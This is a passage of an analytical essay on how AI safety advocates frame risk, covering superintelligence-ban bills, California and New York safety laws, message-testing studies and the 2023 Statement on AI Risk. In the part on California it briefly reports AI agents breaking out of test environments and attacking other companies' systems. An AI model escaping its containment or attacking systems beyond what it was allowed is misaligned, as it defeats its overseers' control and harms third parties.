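| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September 2026 | Superintelligence, and for a time all advanced AI development | Permanently for superintelligence; until a new agency has rules in place for the rest | The US government, with prison terms of up to 20 years |

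The 2023 letter was the most immediate of these proposals, since it would have interrupted work that laboratories were doing or about to do, but none of them paused. The 2025 statement was much stricter about superintelligence but did not restrict ordinary AI products, which made it easier to sign. Its supporters included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser.

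The 2026 bill combines the ban with a pause and a form of licensing. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that companies would have to submit plans to a new Department of Artificial Intelligence before development and get its approval before public release. The bill would also ban systems with "precursor" traits, such as an ability to deceive people, modify themselves or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. In *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity. Matching human performance is a far lower threshold than the word superintelligence suggests, so the ban could cover systems people already use, depending on how a court read "broad range".

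Anyone who accepts MIRI's diagnosis has little choice but to favour a halt. The racing diagnosis can also support one, since a ban that binds everyone removes the fear of being overtaken. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes current OpenAI and Google DeepMind employees who endorsed the bill. One, the software engineer Swante Scholz, thought the most likely result of carrying on was an "existential catastrophe for humanity". Some safety campaigners were more hesitant. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI praised the sponsors but told Roll Call that his group wanted "a more measured approach".

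Opponents say that if the United States stops, China will not. Casar answered that companies in other industries do not get to set safety rules according to their own appetite for risk. This is a good argument against relying on voluntary restraint, but it does not address China. Sanders did better by pointing out that Ronald Reagan negotiated a nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev despite opposing communism. The bill would also commit the United States to seeking an international ban. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that if a superintelligence would kill everyone no matter who built it, neither country could gain by cheating. That argument can persuade only governments that accept its premise, and Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

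Verification is the harder part, because a forbidden training run may look much like other work in a data centre, whereas Cold War inspectors could count missiles. Every gain in efficiency also reduces the computing power such a run needs. The bill has not become law, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

### What became law

California came closest to a stronger remedy in 2024, when its legislature passed state senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down and undergo yearly outside audits. The state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just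 as dangerous.

Newsom then convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Three months later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report critical incidents within 15 days. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry and dropped safety and liability provisions.

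New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026). They must register with the state, publish safety frameworks and reports on their models, and disclose critical incidents within 72 hours. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have banned companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul had that ban removed in negotiations before she signed the bill. An Illinois law, also due to take effect in 2027, adds independent audits.

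So in both large states, legislators began with limits on what companies could do and ended with duties to disclose, partly because almost nobody objects to disclosure. Supporters of research get data, supporters of licences get rules they can build on, and companies keep the right to decide what they release. There is also a respectable case for disclosure on its merits. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow.

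The legislators accepted much of the advocates' diagnosis. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk to include a model that escapes its developer's control and contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. Many politicians would have found this fear eccentric in 2020, but Californian law now defines it and links it to a duty to publish a document. SB 53 also uses the 10^26 threshold to define frontier models. Most of the Claude models of 2026 would fall below it, according to Kaplan's figures.

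Publication also depends on what a company is willing to show. Anthropic invited METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, to conduct the assessment reported in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. METR could at least tell readers that there were redactions. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic has since proposed to publish how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company divides its computing power. It plans to let several outside organisations check the figures from inside the company.

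California may yet go further. After AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of test environments and attacked other companies' systems, Newsom revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*). In *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), he told officials to study a "kill switch" for the most advanced models and whether to place outside inspectors permanently in laboratories. Earlier that month he had signed a law to certify such inspectors. By 1 December, four lawmakers had drafted bills based on the report that resulted from the order, and one state senator had proposed a bill on the pace of AI development (Wolffe, 2026, *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI*). The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised "real shutdown authority".

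The federal government could undo some of this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a House Republican and a House Democrat drafted a bill in June 2026 to override state AI laws for three years. Trump had already warned the states not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that six months after his warning they were increasingly doing so.

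### Whether the diagnosis decides the remedy

Benford and Snow called it an empirical question how far a diagnosis limits the remedies that seem reasonable. In the AI debate, it does rule some out. A follower of MIRI has little reason to trust licences, because no examiner would know what a safe superintelligence looked like. Someone who blames concentrated corporate power is unlikely to want public money spent on a safety team at OpenAI. Only people who blame utilitarians would see sense in Hendrycks's proposal to block their influence inside AI companies.

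People who accept the technical diagnosis can still disagree about which of the remaining remedies to choose. In 2023 OpenAI and MIRI shared that diagnosis, but OpenAI chose research and kept building, while MIRI wanted everyone to stop. They disagreed about how long a solution would take, and OpenAI, unlike MIRI, had products to sell. That year's open letter drew all four remedies from a single diagnosis. Its signatories wanted a pause, new regulatory authorities with a system of audits and certification, tracking of large pools of computing power, and public money for technical safety research.

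A group's preferred remedy may also shape its diagnosis. A company that wants to keep building AI has good reason to prefer a diagnosis that calls for research, as do its researchers. These few prominent cases cannot settle the direction of influence. A fair test would need to record whether the diagnosis or the remedy came first in the statements of many groups, including obscure ones.

Newsom's change of mind is hard to explain by a change in how the problem was diagnosed. SB 1047's supporters warned him in 2024 that companies could lose control of their models, but he vetoed the bill and its shutdown requirement. Two years later, after the agents had escaped, he asked officials how to impose such a requirement for much the same reason.

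## What moves people to act: severity, urgency and the sense that action can work

Robert Benford studied motivational framing, or giving people reasons to act, in the American nuclear disarmament movement. He found that activists, recruits and supporters gave one another four kinds of reason, which he called vocabularies of motive.

### Four vocabularies of motive

Severity is how bad the problem is, and the title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* expresses this about as strongly as possible. Urgency is how little time remains. The former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon appealed to it when he said that people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Bright (2026), in *The anti-AI uprising is here*, links his remark to growing public worry. Efficacy is the belief that action can work. Bernie Sanders appealed to it when he cited Reagan's treaty with Gorbachev.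 Propriety is the sense that taking part is right, or a duty, whatever the chances of success.

These reasons for acting can weaken or make up for one another. In Benford and Snow's terms, the disarmament activists' talk of severity and urgency had weakened their sense of efficacy, the belief that action can work. Propriety, the sense that acting is right, made up for this because it can move people to act even when success is unlikely.

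In that case the activists had discouraged themselves, but they may have discouraged their audiences too. *Scared stiff* (1986), published in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that many people had been numbed by "bombing run" tactics, in which speakers described what a bomb would do to the listeners' own city. It recommended appeals to anger, love, hope and action instead.

Warnings of extinction from AI could easily have the same effect. If any company or army could build an AI that causes extinction, as MIRI holds, only a halt that binds every country would be enough, and that looks hopeless to someone with a few spare hours to give. If the deadline is only a few years away, there is hardly time to pass a law, let alone negotiate a treaty.

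Many people already feel they have little control over AI. In King's College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use*, a survey of 2,055 British adults in June 2026, 70 per cent thought avoiding AI would be difficult or impossible. This is only indirect evidence about politics, because the question was about avoiding AI rather than regulating it. Devlin (2026), who leads the institute that published the survey, objects in *Down with AI doom* to the idea that technology arrives and society can only adapt, because it makes change "seem inevitable when it is actually a choice".

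Effective altruism may be part of the reason AI safety advocates have kept at it for years, since it gives many of them a sense of duty. People outside the movement hear that AI risk is severe and urgent, but the movement hasn't given them that sense of duty.

Still, the threat of mass death can draw large crowds. On 12 June 1982, about three-quarters of a million people marched through New York for nuclear disarmament, according to *Calling to Halt*, a chapter on the nuclear freeze campaign. Their demand was simple enough to fit on a placard. They wanted both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. Danger alone does not explain the turnout. The Doomsday Clock, which shows how close experts at the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists think the world is to catastrophe, stood at four minutes to midnight that year. By 2023 it stood at 90 seconds, but no comparable march took place. David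 Meyer, who studies nuclear protest, observes that the attention an issue gets need not follow its urgency.

### An American test of eighteen messages

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find which would make people most likely to act, such as by signing a petition or contacting a local representative. The messages covered six themes, with three messages on each: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction.

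Their method was maximum difference scaling, or MaxDiff, in which a respondent sees four messages at a time and picks the most and least compelling. Suppose the messages are about jobs, children, weapons and extinction, and someone picks jobs as the most compelling and extinction as the least. We then know that the respondent ranks jobs above the other three, and both children and weapons above extinction. This settles five of the six possible pairs, leaving only children against weapons. Each respondent answered 15 such questions, each with four messages chosen at random from 18, and so saw each message a little over three times on average.

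The simplest way to score a message is:

score = (times picked as most compelling − times picked as least compelling) ÷ times shown

Here is how that would work with invented numbers, if 100 people all saw the same four messages once:

| Message about | Most compelling | Least compelling | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jobs | 40 | 10 | +0.30 |
| Children | 35 | 15 | +0.20 |
| Weapons | 15 | 25 | −0.10 |
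| Extinction | 10 | 50 | −0.40 |

In the real test, messages about jobs had the highest average score. Messages about children also did very well, and their scores varied least from one message to another. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored in the middle and appealed mostly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Existential risk scored lowest overall and was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it ranked fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

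MaxDiff gives only relative results. In the invented example, the scores would add up to zero and one message would come last whether all four messages moved people to act or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues also don't report a comparison group that saw no message, so their test cannot show whether a warning of extinction makes people more likely to act than no message at all.

Averages can also mislead a small protest group. In the invented example, ten people found extinction the most compelling message, and they might be the ones willing to give up their weekends. A protest group can survive on a few fervent supporters, unlike a petition, which needs many people but only mild support from each.

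The wording of individual messages also complicates the results. One mental health message, about an AI that was a good therapist "until it made me doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for its whole theme, which was about zero without it. Three messages are a small sample of what a campaigner could say about extinction, although the researchers did find that the theme mattered more than the persuasive tactic.

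Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, argue that campaigners should start with everyday harms. People who believe that may unintentionally write livelier messages about jobs.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons why extinction warnings are weak. People avoid reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to engage with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The crowd that protested against nuclear weapons in 1982 counts against the first reason, since nuclear war also reminds people of their own death. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people then had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that many had lived through the bombing of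 cities in the Second World War. This reply makes the lack of personal experience a more convincing explanation than the fear of death.

The researchers used Google searches as a rough check on what people do outside surveys. Searches for "AI extinction" rose in May 2023, when prominent researchers signed a statement about the risk, but remained rare. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicide of Adam Raine, a Californian teenager, and the lawsuit over his use of a chatbot. Searches reflect curiosity more than commitment, and the researchers warn that the data are volatile.

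### A British trial of willingness to act

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, wanted to know why so few people who worry about AI act on that worry. It called this gap between worry and action the "mobilization gap" in a funding proposal on Manifund, a website where donors support charitable projects. It planned to show different AI harms to different groups of people, then measure both their intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition.

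A preregistered trial published in March 2026 covered 3,467 British adults. The researchers had recorded their plans in advance, which left them less freedom to pick out flattering results. On their index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harms to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. The scores are relative to one another, so 14 does not mean that 14 per cent of people would act.

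By the end, over a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. Signing is better evidence than a stated intention, although it takes only a few seconds. The figure combines people who had read about different harms, so on its own it does not show which harm led them to sign.

Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act over harm that was already happening and harm to others they felt responsible for. The case of Robert Williams fits this pattern. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested Williams, a Black man, after a facial recognition system misidentified him. The case had a named victim and an obvious culprit, and Waging Nonviolence describes the arrest as a rallying point for activists.

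The finding about anger is weaker than the ranking of harms, because researchers can randomly assign what people read but not whether they get angry, and people who anger easily may also sign petitions easily. If anger does cause action, it matters whom a warning blames. The accusation that companies are gambling with people's lives gives the public someone to be angry with, which the technical diagnosis does not. In *UK Compass*, a study of British opinion that tested five policy messages, the most successful named an actor, a tangible consequence and a clear remedy. In 2023 the writer Erik Hoel, whom Transformer quotes, recommended that AI safety advocates copy the climate movement's "panic, lobbying, and outrage", though the trial supports outrage more than panic.

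Both studies ranked jobs above extinction, but they could hardly have agreed on which message ranked first, because the Americans saw no messages about the environment and the British trial did not treat harm to children as a separate topic. Both also predate September 2026, when Coxon's resignation brought warnings of extinction to a much larger audience. People may hear such a warning differently when it comes from a man who has just left one of the companies.

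A better test would ask more of people. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), participants rated their support for a petition before and after talking to a chatbot, and could then sign the real petition with their name and email address. They could also donate part of their payment, or raise up to £3 for the cause by clicking repeatedly at 3p a click. Clicking demands less than joining a protest, but it does distinguish people who are willing to make an effort from those who express support only to be polite. Larger samples would also help, such as the 31,324 Americans in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions* (2026), which compared 17 ways of encouraging climate advocacy.

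### Why the most worrying harm may not move people most

Warnings of extinction are fairly effective at raising concern. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) surveyed the audience of a talk and two-sided conversation at Harvard. The median estimate of the existential risk from advanced AI, if developers carried on unimpeded, rose from 50 per cent to 70 per cent. Afterwards, 96 per cent agreed that the risk should be a global priority. People who attend an event on AI risk are not typical, as the initial median of 50 per cent suggests, and the reported results cover their beliefs, not their later actions.

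Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found a similar effect in experiments with 10,800 people in Britain and the United States. Reading about existential risk made participants more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about immediate harms. This is good evidence against the complaint that such warnings distract the public, though it leaves open whether they distract politicians or donors.

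Nevertheless, the harm that worries people most may not be the one they are most willing to act on. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* reported Social Change Lab's finding that autonomous weapons were the issue most likely to make the public see AI as a threat, but environmental harms ranked highest for willingness to act. In a Seismic Foundation survey in five countries, slightly more people worried about AI's effect on relationships (60 per cent) than on jobs (57 per cent), but jobs ranked well above relationships on the British index of willingness to act.

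One reason is that being worried and taking action involve different judgements. To decide how worried to be, a person has to consider how bad and how likely the harm is. To decide whether to go to a meeting, they also have to consider whether going would make a difference. Suppose extinction is 100,000 times as bad as an unwanted data centre, and one more volunteer raises the chance of preventing extinction by one in a billion but the chance of stopping the data centre by one in a thousand. The volunteer would then do ten times as much good at the data centre's planning meeting. These numbers are invented, and AI safety advocates would put their own influence far higher. But someone can fully accept the warning about extinction and still have a sensible reason to go to the planning meeting instead.

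People may also see a problem as theirs alone to solve. In Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups, participants cared deeply about losing their jobs to AI but rarely saw this as a political matter. They thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. This kind of worry is more likely to lead people to retrain than to protest, which may explain why job loss came first when Americans chose between messages but ranked behind the environment in Britain.

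### Legislators and marchers

Campaigners who talk about extinction have done better with politicians than with crowds. With a team of three, ControlAI persuaded over a hundred British parliamentarians from different parties to publicly support its call for AI safety measures. *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* also credits it with leading the effort behind two debates in the House of Lords and a cross-party amendment to a government bill in March 2026. That analysis compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns, including Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, and recommends giving ControlAI more money. The analysis is sympathetic, but the parliamentarians' support is public and easy to check. These results are modest, since a debate or an amendment need not change the law.

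PauseAI has a weaker record with street protests. In February 2026 it helped to organise a march past the London offices of OpenAI and other technology companies, which *One year of PauseAI UK* calls the largest protest ever held exclusively about the risks of AI. Around 300 people took part, but half came with Pull the Plug, a group concerned with the harms AI is already doing, which leaves about 150 for PauseAI. By comparison, a petition against a data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected over 1,800 signatures.

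The message may not be the only reason for the low turnout. PauseAI argues for a movement built on extinction risk in *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*. One reader asked in the comments how the group was telling its volunteers that it had money only until October.

Politicians and the public may need different reasons to act more than they need different accounts of the danger. A member of Parliament who accepts the argument can sign a statement the same day, question a minister or propose an amendment. ControlAI asks them for something small and specific that they can clearly do, so they have less reason to doubt that they can act effectively. A member of the public who accepts the same argument may hear only that the world needs a treaty. A fair comparison of the two groups would give the public the extinction message with an equally specific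 task, such as writing to their representative before a particular vote.

Trippenbach and colleagues doubt that persuading politicians is enough. They expect legislators to give in to the industry's lobbyists unless voters care about the subject, so they would first mobilise people over jobs and children. Any resulting safety tests, audits and liability rules might also reduce the larger dangers. They admit that such a campaign could stall after an easy win, such as age limits on chatbots. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* likewise suggests that AI safety advocates may need a broader base to get what they want.

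But the new supporters might want something else. Leicht points out that public support for AI regulation does not come mainly from arguments about safety. A group that warns ministers about extinction and voters about losing their jobs should also expect each audience to find out what it told the other.

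## The 2023 Statement on AI Risk: linking AI to pandemics and nuclear war

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety tried to write a warning that ministers, company heads and the public could all accept. In one sentence of 22 words, it asked the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority like pandemics and nuclear war. The statement is the model case of frame bridging in AI safety advocacy because it contains little apart from that comparison.

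### Twenty-two words and 350 signatures

The Center first showed the text to a few well-known experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had quit Google that month to speak more freely about the dangers of AI. Roose (2023) reports in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* that the text then reached several large laboratories, where some employees signed it.

More than 350 people had signed by 30 May, the day of publication. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and two of the three researchers who shared a Turing Award for their work on neural networks, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The third, Yann LeCun, did not sign, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that no leaders from Meta, his employer, had signed. The full list in the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* also includes Bill Gates,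 the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, a former United Nations disarmament chief and several professors from Beijing.

Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director, told Roose that he wanted to unite experts who disagreed about the particular dangers or about what to do. He said a "very large menu of 30 potential interventions" would have diluted the message. Such a list would also have drawn fewer signatures. If each of 30 proposals put off a tenth of the people still willing to sign, only about 4% of the original group would be left (0.9^30 ≈ 0.04).

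In its preamble, the Center said that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that it wanted to create "common knowledge" of how many experts shared that concern. Common knowledge requires that the experts who share a concern also know that the others share it. A researcher who worries about extinction but expects colleagues to laugh will keep quiet, which gives equally worried colleagues a reason to keep quiet too. A public list of names can end this silence quickly. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had expressed their worries only in private.

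The organisers wrote in *Statement on AI Extinction*, an online forum announcement, that they hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of opinions that people can voice without seeming extreme. Hendrycks gave Australia's ABC News a plainer reason in *Tech world warns risk of extinction from AI*, saying that the public "deserves to know what the stakes are".

### What the sentence leaves out

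The opening phrase, "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI", does not specify how AI would cause extinction. It could cover a machine that escapes human control, a terrorist who uses a chatbot to design a virus, or a war between automated armies. In the Center's longer account, published the following month, Hendrycks and colleagues listed four sources of catastrophe: malicious use, racing, careless organisations and rogue AI. Someone who believed in only one of these could still sign the statement. The statement also does not assign blame, so Sam Altman could sign it without accusing OpenAI of anything.

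The statement calls for making AI extinction risk "a global priority" without specifying any action, and "mitigating" could mean anything from a research grant to a worldwide ban. In Benford and Snow's terms, it offers half a diagnosis, since it names a problem but not who or what is responsible, and almost no prognosis, or proposed solution. The pause letter, published two months earlier, had both, and few people at the leading laboratories signed it.

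The frame bridging is in the statement's last ten words, "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". The word "other" puts AI in the same class as two dangers that governments already spend money on. The statement gives no argument for this grouping and leaves open how similar the three dangers are. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert who signed the statement, wrote two days later in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI* that he did not think AI could cause human extinction. He had understood the sentence to mean that AI was about as serious as pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". He admitted he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction".

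Schneier signed because of the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war, even though he rejected the extinction frame it was supposed to convey. His case is unusually direct evidence of how frame bridging worked on a signatory. Nobody knows how many others read the sentence as he did, so the 350 names are not a count of people who feared extinction.

The vagueness also meant that signing committed nobody to anything. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, wrote that industry leaders who thought their existing systems or the next ones might wipe us out should immediately shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. None did, and Lazar and colleagues concluded that most signatories must think runaway AI was still a long way off.

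### For whom the link was new

Frame bridging needs frames that are compatible in outlook but not yet connected. The three dangers are fairly compatible, since each could kill people in many countries at once and no government can protect its citizens alone. In the press release, Hendrycks argued that COVID-19 had caught the public unprepared, so governments should set up institutions for AI early. He also argued that the history of nuclear weapons showed that rival states could cooperate against a common danger. The fit is poorer in one respect, because AI, unlike a pandemic, is also a product that governments want their industries to sell.

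Whether the frames were unconnected depends on the audience. Nick Bostrom had listed nuclear war, engineered diseases and badly programmed superintelligence together in a 2002 paper on existential risks. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance that each would destroy humanity's long-term potential within a century. He put it at about 1 in 10 for AI, 1 in 30 for engineered pandemics and 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war. Ord's readers would have found nothing new in the link. They might even have thought the statement understated the risk from AI by setting it beside one that Ord considered a hundred times smaller.

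In government, by contrast, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #9* recalled that the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, had laughed at the idea of extinction from AI only a few months before the statement. For officials who shared her reaction, and for many newspaper readers, the statement was frame bridging. The wider public was somewhere in between. The press release cited a poll in which 61 per cent of Americans believed that AI threatened humanity's future. Many people were therefore already afraid, but they may not have thought of AI as a risk for governments to plan for, as they do for pandemics.

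### An atomic agency for AI

People who compared AI to nuclear weapons could point to an existing agency as a model for governing it. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and sends inspectors to check that material is not diverted into weapons. Altman and two colleagues proposed something similar for AI about a week before the Center published its statement. In June 2023 the United Nations secretary-general, António Guterres, told reporters that he would be favourable to the idea. In *Secretary-General Urges Broad Engagement from All Stakeholders*, he explained that he liked the IAEA's expertise and its limited regulatory powers, but that only member states could create such a body. In later remarks published by the United Nations, he mentioned the international civil aviation agency and the climate panel as other possible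 models.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Many discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most of those stress how badly the model fits. The main differences are these:

| | Nuclear weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Use | A narrow class of military technology | Products used throughout the economy |
| Builders | Governments | Mostly private companies |
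| Copying | Each bomb needs scarce nuclear material | Anyone who has a trained model's files can copy them |
| Inspection | Inspectors can find and measure the material | Software is hard to detect and changes quickly |
| Agreement about the danger | Widespread after Hiroshima | Experts still disagree |

Some researchers propose getting around the inspection problem by controlling advanced chips as uranium is controlled, since only a few companies supply them. But chips are harder to find than uranium because they give off no radiation. Controls on chips may also come too late once somebody has released a trained model's parameters.

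Hatz thinks the analogy is useful even where it fails. In 1946, for example, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, seeing it as an attempt to preserve America's lead. Anyone designing an AI agency can learn from this that rivals will distrust a plan that freezes one country's advantage. Hatz adds that the plan's existence makes similarly ambitious proposals for AI easier to discuss.

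This is a good defence of the scholars, who spell out the differences, but a politician who hears "like nuclear war" in a speech hears only the similarity. Hatz also chose works that use nuclear history to make recommendations about AI, so we cannot tell from her review how many researchers considered the analogy and dropped it.

Someone who accepts the comparison with nuclear weapons could support international cooperation, such as inspections, but also sabotage or a faster race to build AI. In 2025 Hendrycks and two co-authors adapted the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, suggesting that states could deter one another from seizing a lead in superintelligence by threatening to sabotage the computing facilities involved. Others have called for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb.

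Some of the works Hatz reviewed propose another remedy, taken from nuclear power, that would make AI developers prove that certain risks stay below a fixed threshold, as reactor operators must. In September 2026, Axios also compared AI to aircraft, which, unlike pandemics, have a manufacturer to blame. It asked readers to imagine Boeing's head of safety announcing before take-off that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and pointed out that almost nobody would accept such a risk from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor.

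### From Downing Street to Bletchley Park

Three leaders repeated the warning within five months. Guterres said in June that experts had declared AI a threat "on a par with the risk of nuclear war". In September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address* (2023). Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, read it out at the Royal Society in October in his *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023).

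The leaders are on record using the statement's wording, but they attached it to their own policies. Von der Leyen urged Parliament to adopt the AI Act quickly. The Commission had proposed that law in 2021, so the statement cannot have prompted it. Sunak told people not to lose sleep over extinction and said that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". He announced Britain's AI testing institute instead. Both wanted an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, although the statement had not mentioned climate change.

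Sunak and Guterres also explained why they took the warning seriously. Sunak said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the biggest developers were warning of these risks themselves. Guterres said the alarm bells about AI were "loudest from the developers who designed it". Neither argued that AI resembled a virus or a bomb. Politicians do not always give their real reasons, but these speeches suggest that the signatories impressed them more than the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war.

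Some events that seem to show the statement's influence happened before the Center published it. The UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023) records that Sunak discussed "existential threats" with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, six days before the statement. Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* called this the first time he had publicly acknowledged such a threat. His AI taskforce also existed before the statement. As evidence of a change in tone, the Center's newsletter cited a White House research plan that mentioned existential risk, but the White House had released the plan a week before the statement.

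Later events better support the case that the statement had influence. Sunak shared it on Twitter and wrote that the government was "looking very carefully at this". In June he announced a global summit on AI safety, at a time when policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). The statement may have encouraged him, but the laboratory heads may also have persuaded him in person the month before. The statement also reached officials and business leaders less visibly, through talks. One signatory, commenting on the organisers' forum announcement, said they almost always showed the sentence and a selection of names when speaking to these audiences.

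The summit met at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Beforehand, Milligan and Deutsch (2023) reported in *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded. The Institute of Export & International Trade reported that 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union had endorsed a declaration recognising AI's "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm".

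The governments accepted that AI could be catastrophic, but their declaration did not mention extinction, pandemics or nuclear war. They went further than the Center had on responsibility. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* says that the developers of the most powerful systems have "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety.

The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off* judged the summit's results limited but close to the best anyone could have expected two weeks earlier. They included further summits and an international scientific report led by Bengio. His appointment gave a leading signatory of the statement a lasting role in advising governments, though his scientific reputation would have made him a strong candidate anyway.

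### Prestige and distraction

Lazar and colleagues criticized the statement the day it was published. They thought the greatest dangers came from people using technology to gain wealth and power, and that the executives who had signed were best placed to do so. They argued that the rules these executives wanted would entrench them further, and accused the executives of wanting to "profit from bringing the people fire, and be trusted as the firefighters".

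They also questioned the comparison, arguing that a global priority should be urgent. In May 2023, they said, a pandemic was still going on and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, while extinction from AI was neither under way nor imminent. They argued that a reckless or malicious person with an AI system would be dangerous long before any machine acted on its own. Schneier, who had signed the statement, agreed that the more urgent harms deserved more weight.

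The Center replied in its newsletter that AI posed many risks and that the same measures could reduce several of them. One example was making developers liable for harm, which the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, had proposed. Liability could apply to copyright infringement as well as to chemical weapons. This is a reasonable defense of the Center, but the one-sentence statement that the company heads signed did not mention liability.

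Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the complaint about distraction as a formal argument:

1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, lets companies direct attention to the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.
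3. Therefore it distracts from the harm that AI is doing today.

The critics' argument is valid, so Swoboda and colleagues dispute its premises. Investment in generative AI did rise nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT's success explains both the investment and the fear. More investment could also pay for work on both present and future problems. The executives signed the statement alongside many academics and public figures who did not share their commercial interests. These replies show that the critics have not proved their case, but not that they are wrong. Uuk also works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk.

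The charge that executives signed to gain access is weak in Britain, since all three had met the prime minister before the statement came out. The charge of distraction is harder to dismiss. In the week before Bletchley, the Institute for Government (2023) reported criticism of the summit's narrow guest list and its "doom-laden focus on hypothetical future risks". But Guterres repeated the warning about extinction and then spent most of his speech on the hatred and lies already spreading online. Sunak promised that his new institute would examine everything from bias to the most extreme risks, though an institute with limited staff has to decide which to test for first.

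## Bioterrorism and national security: from AI safety to AI security

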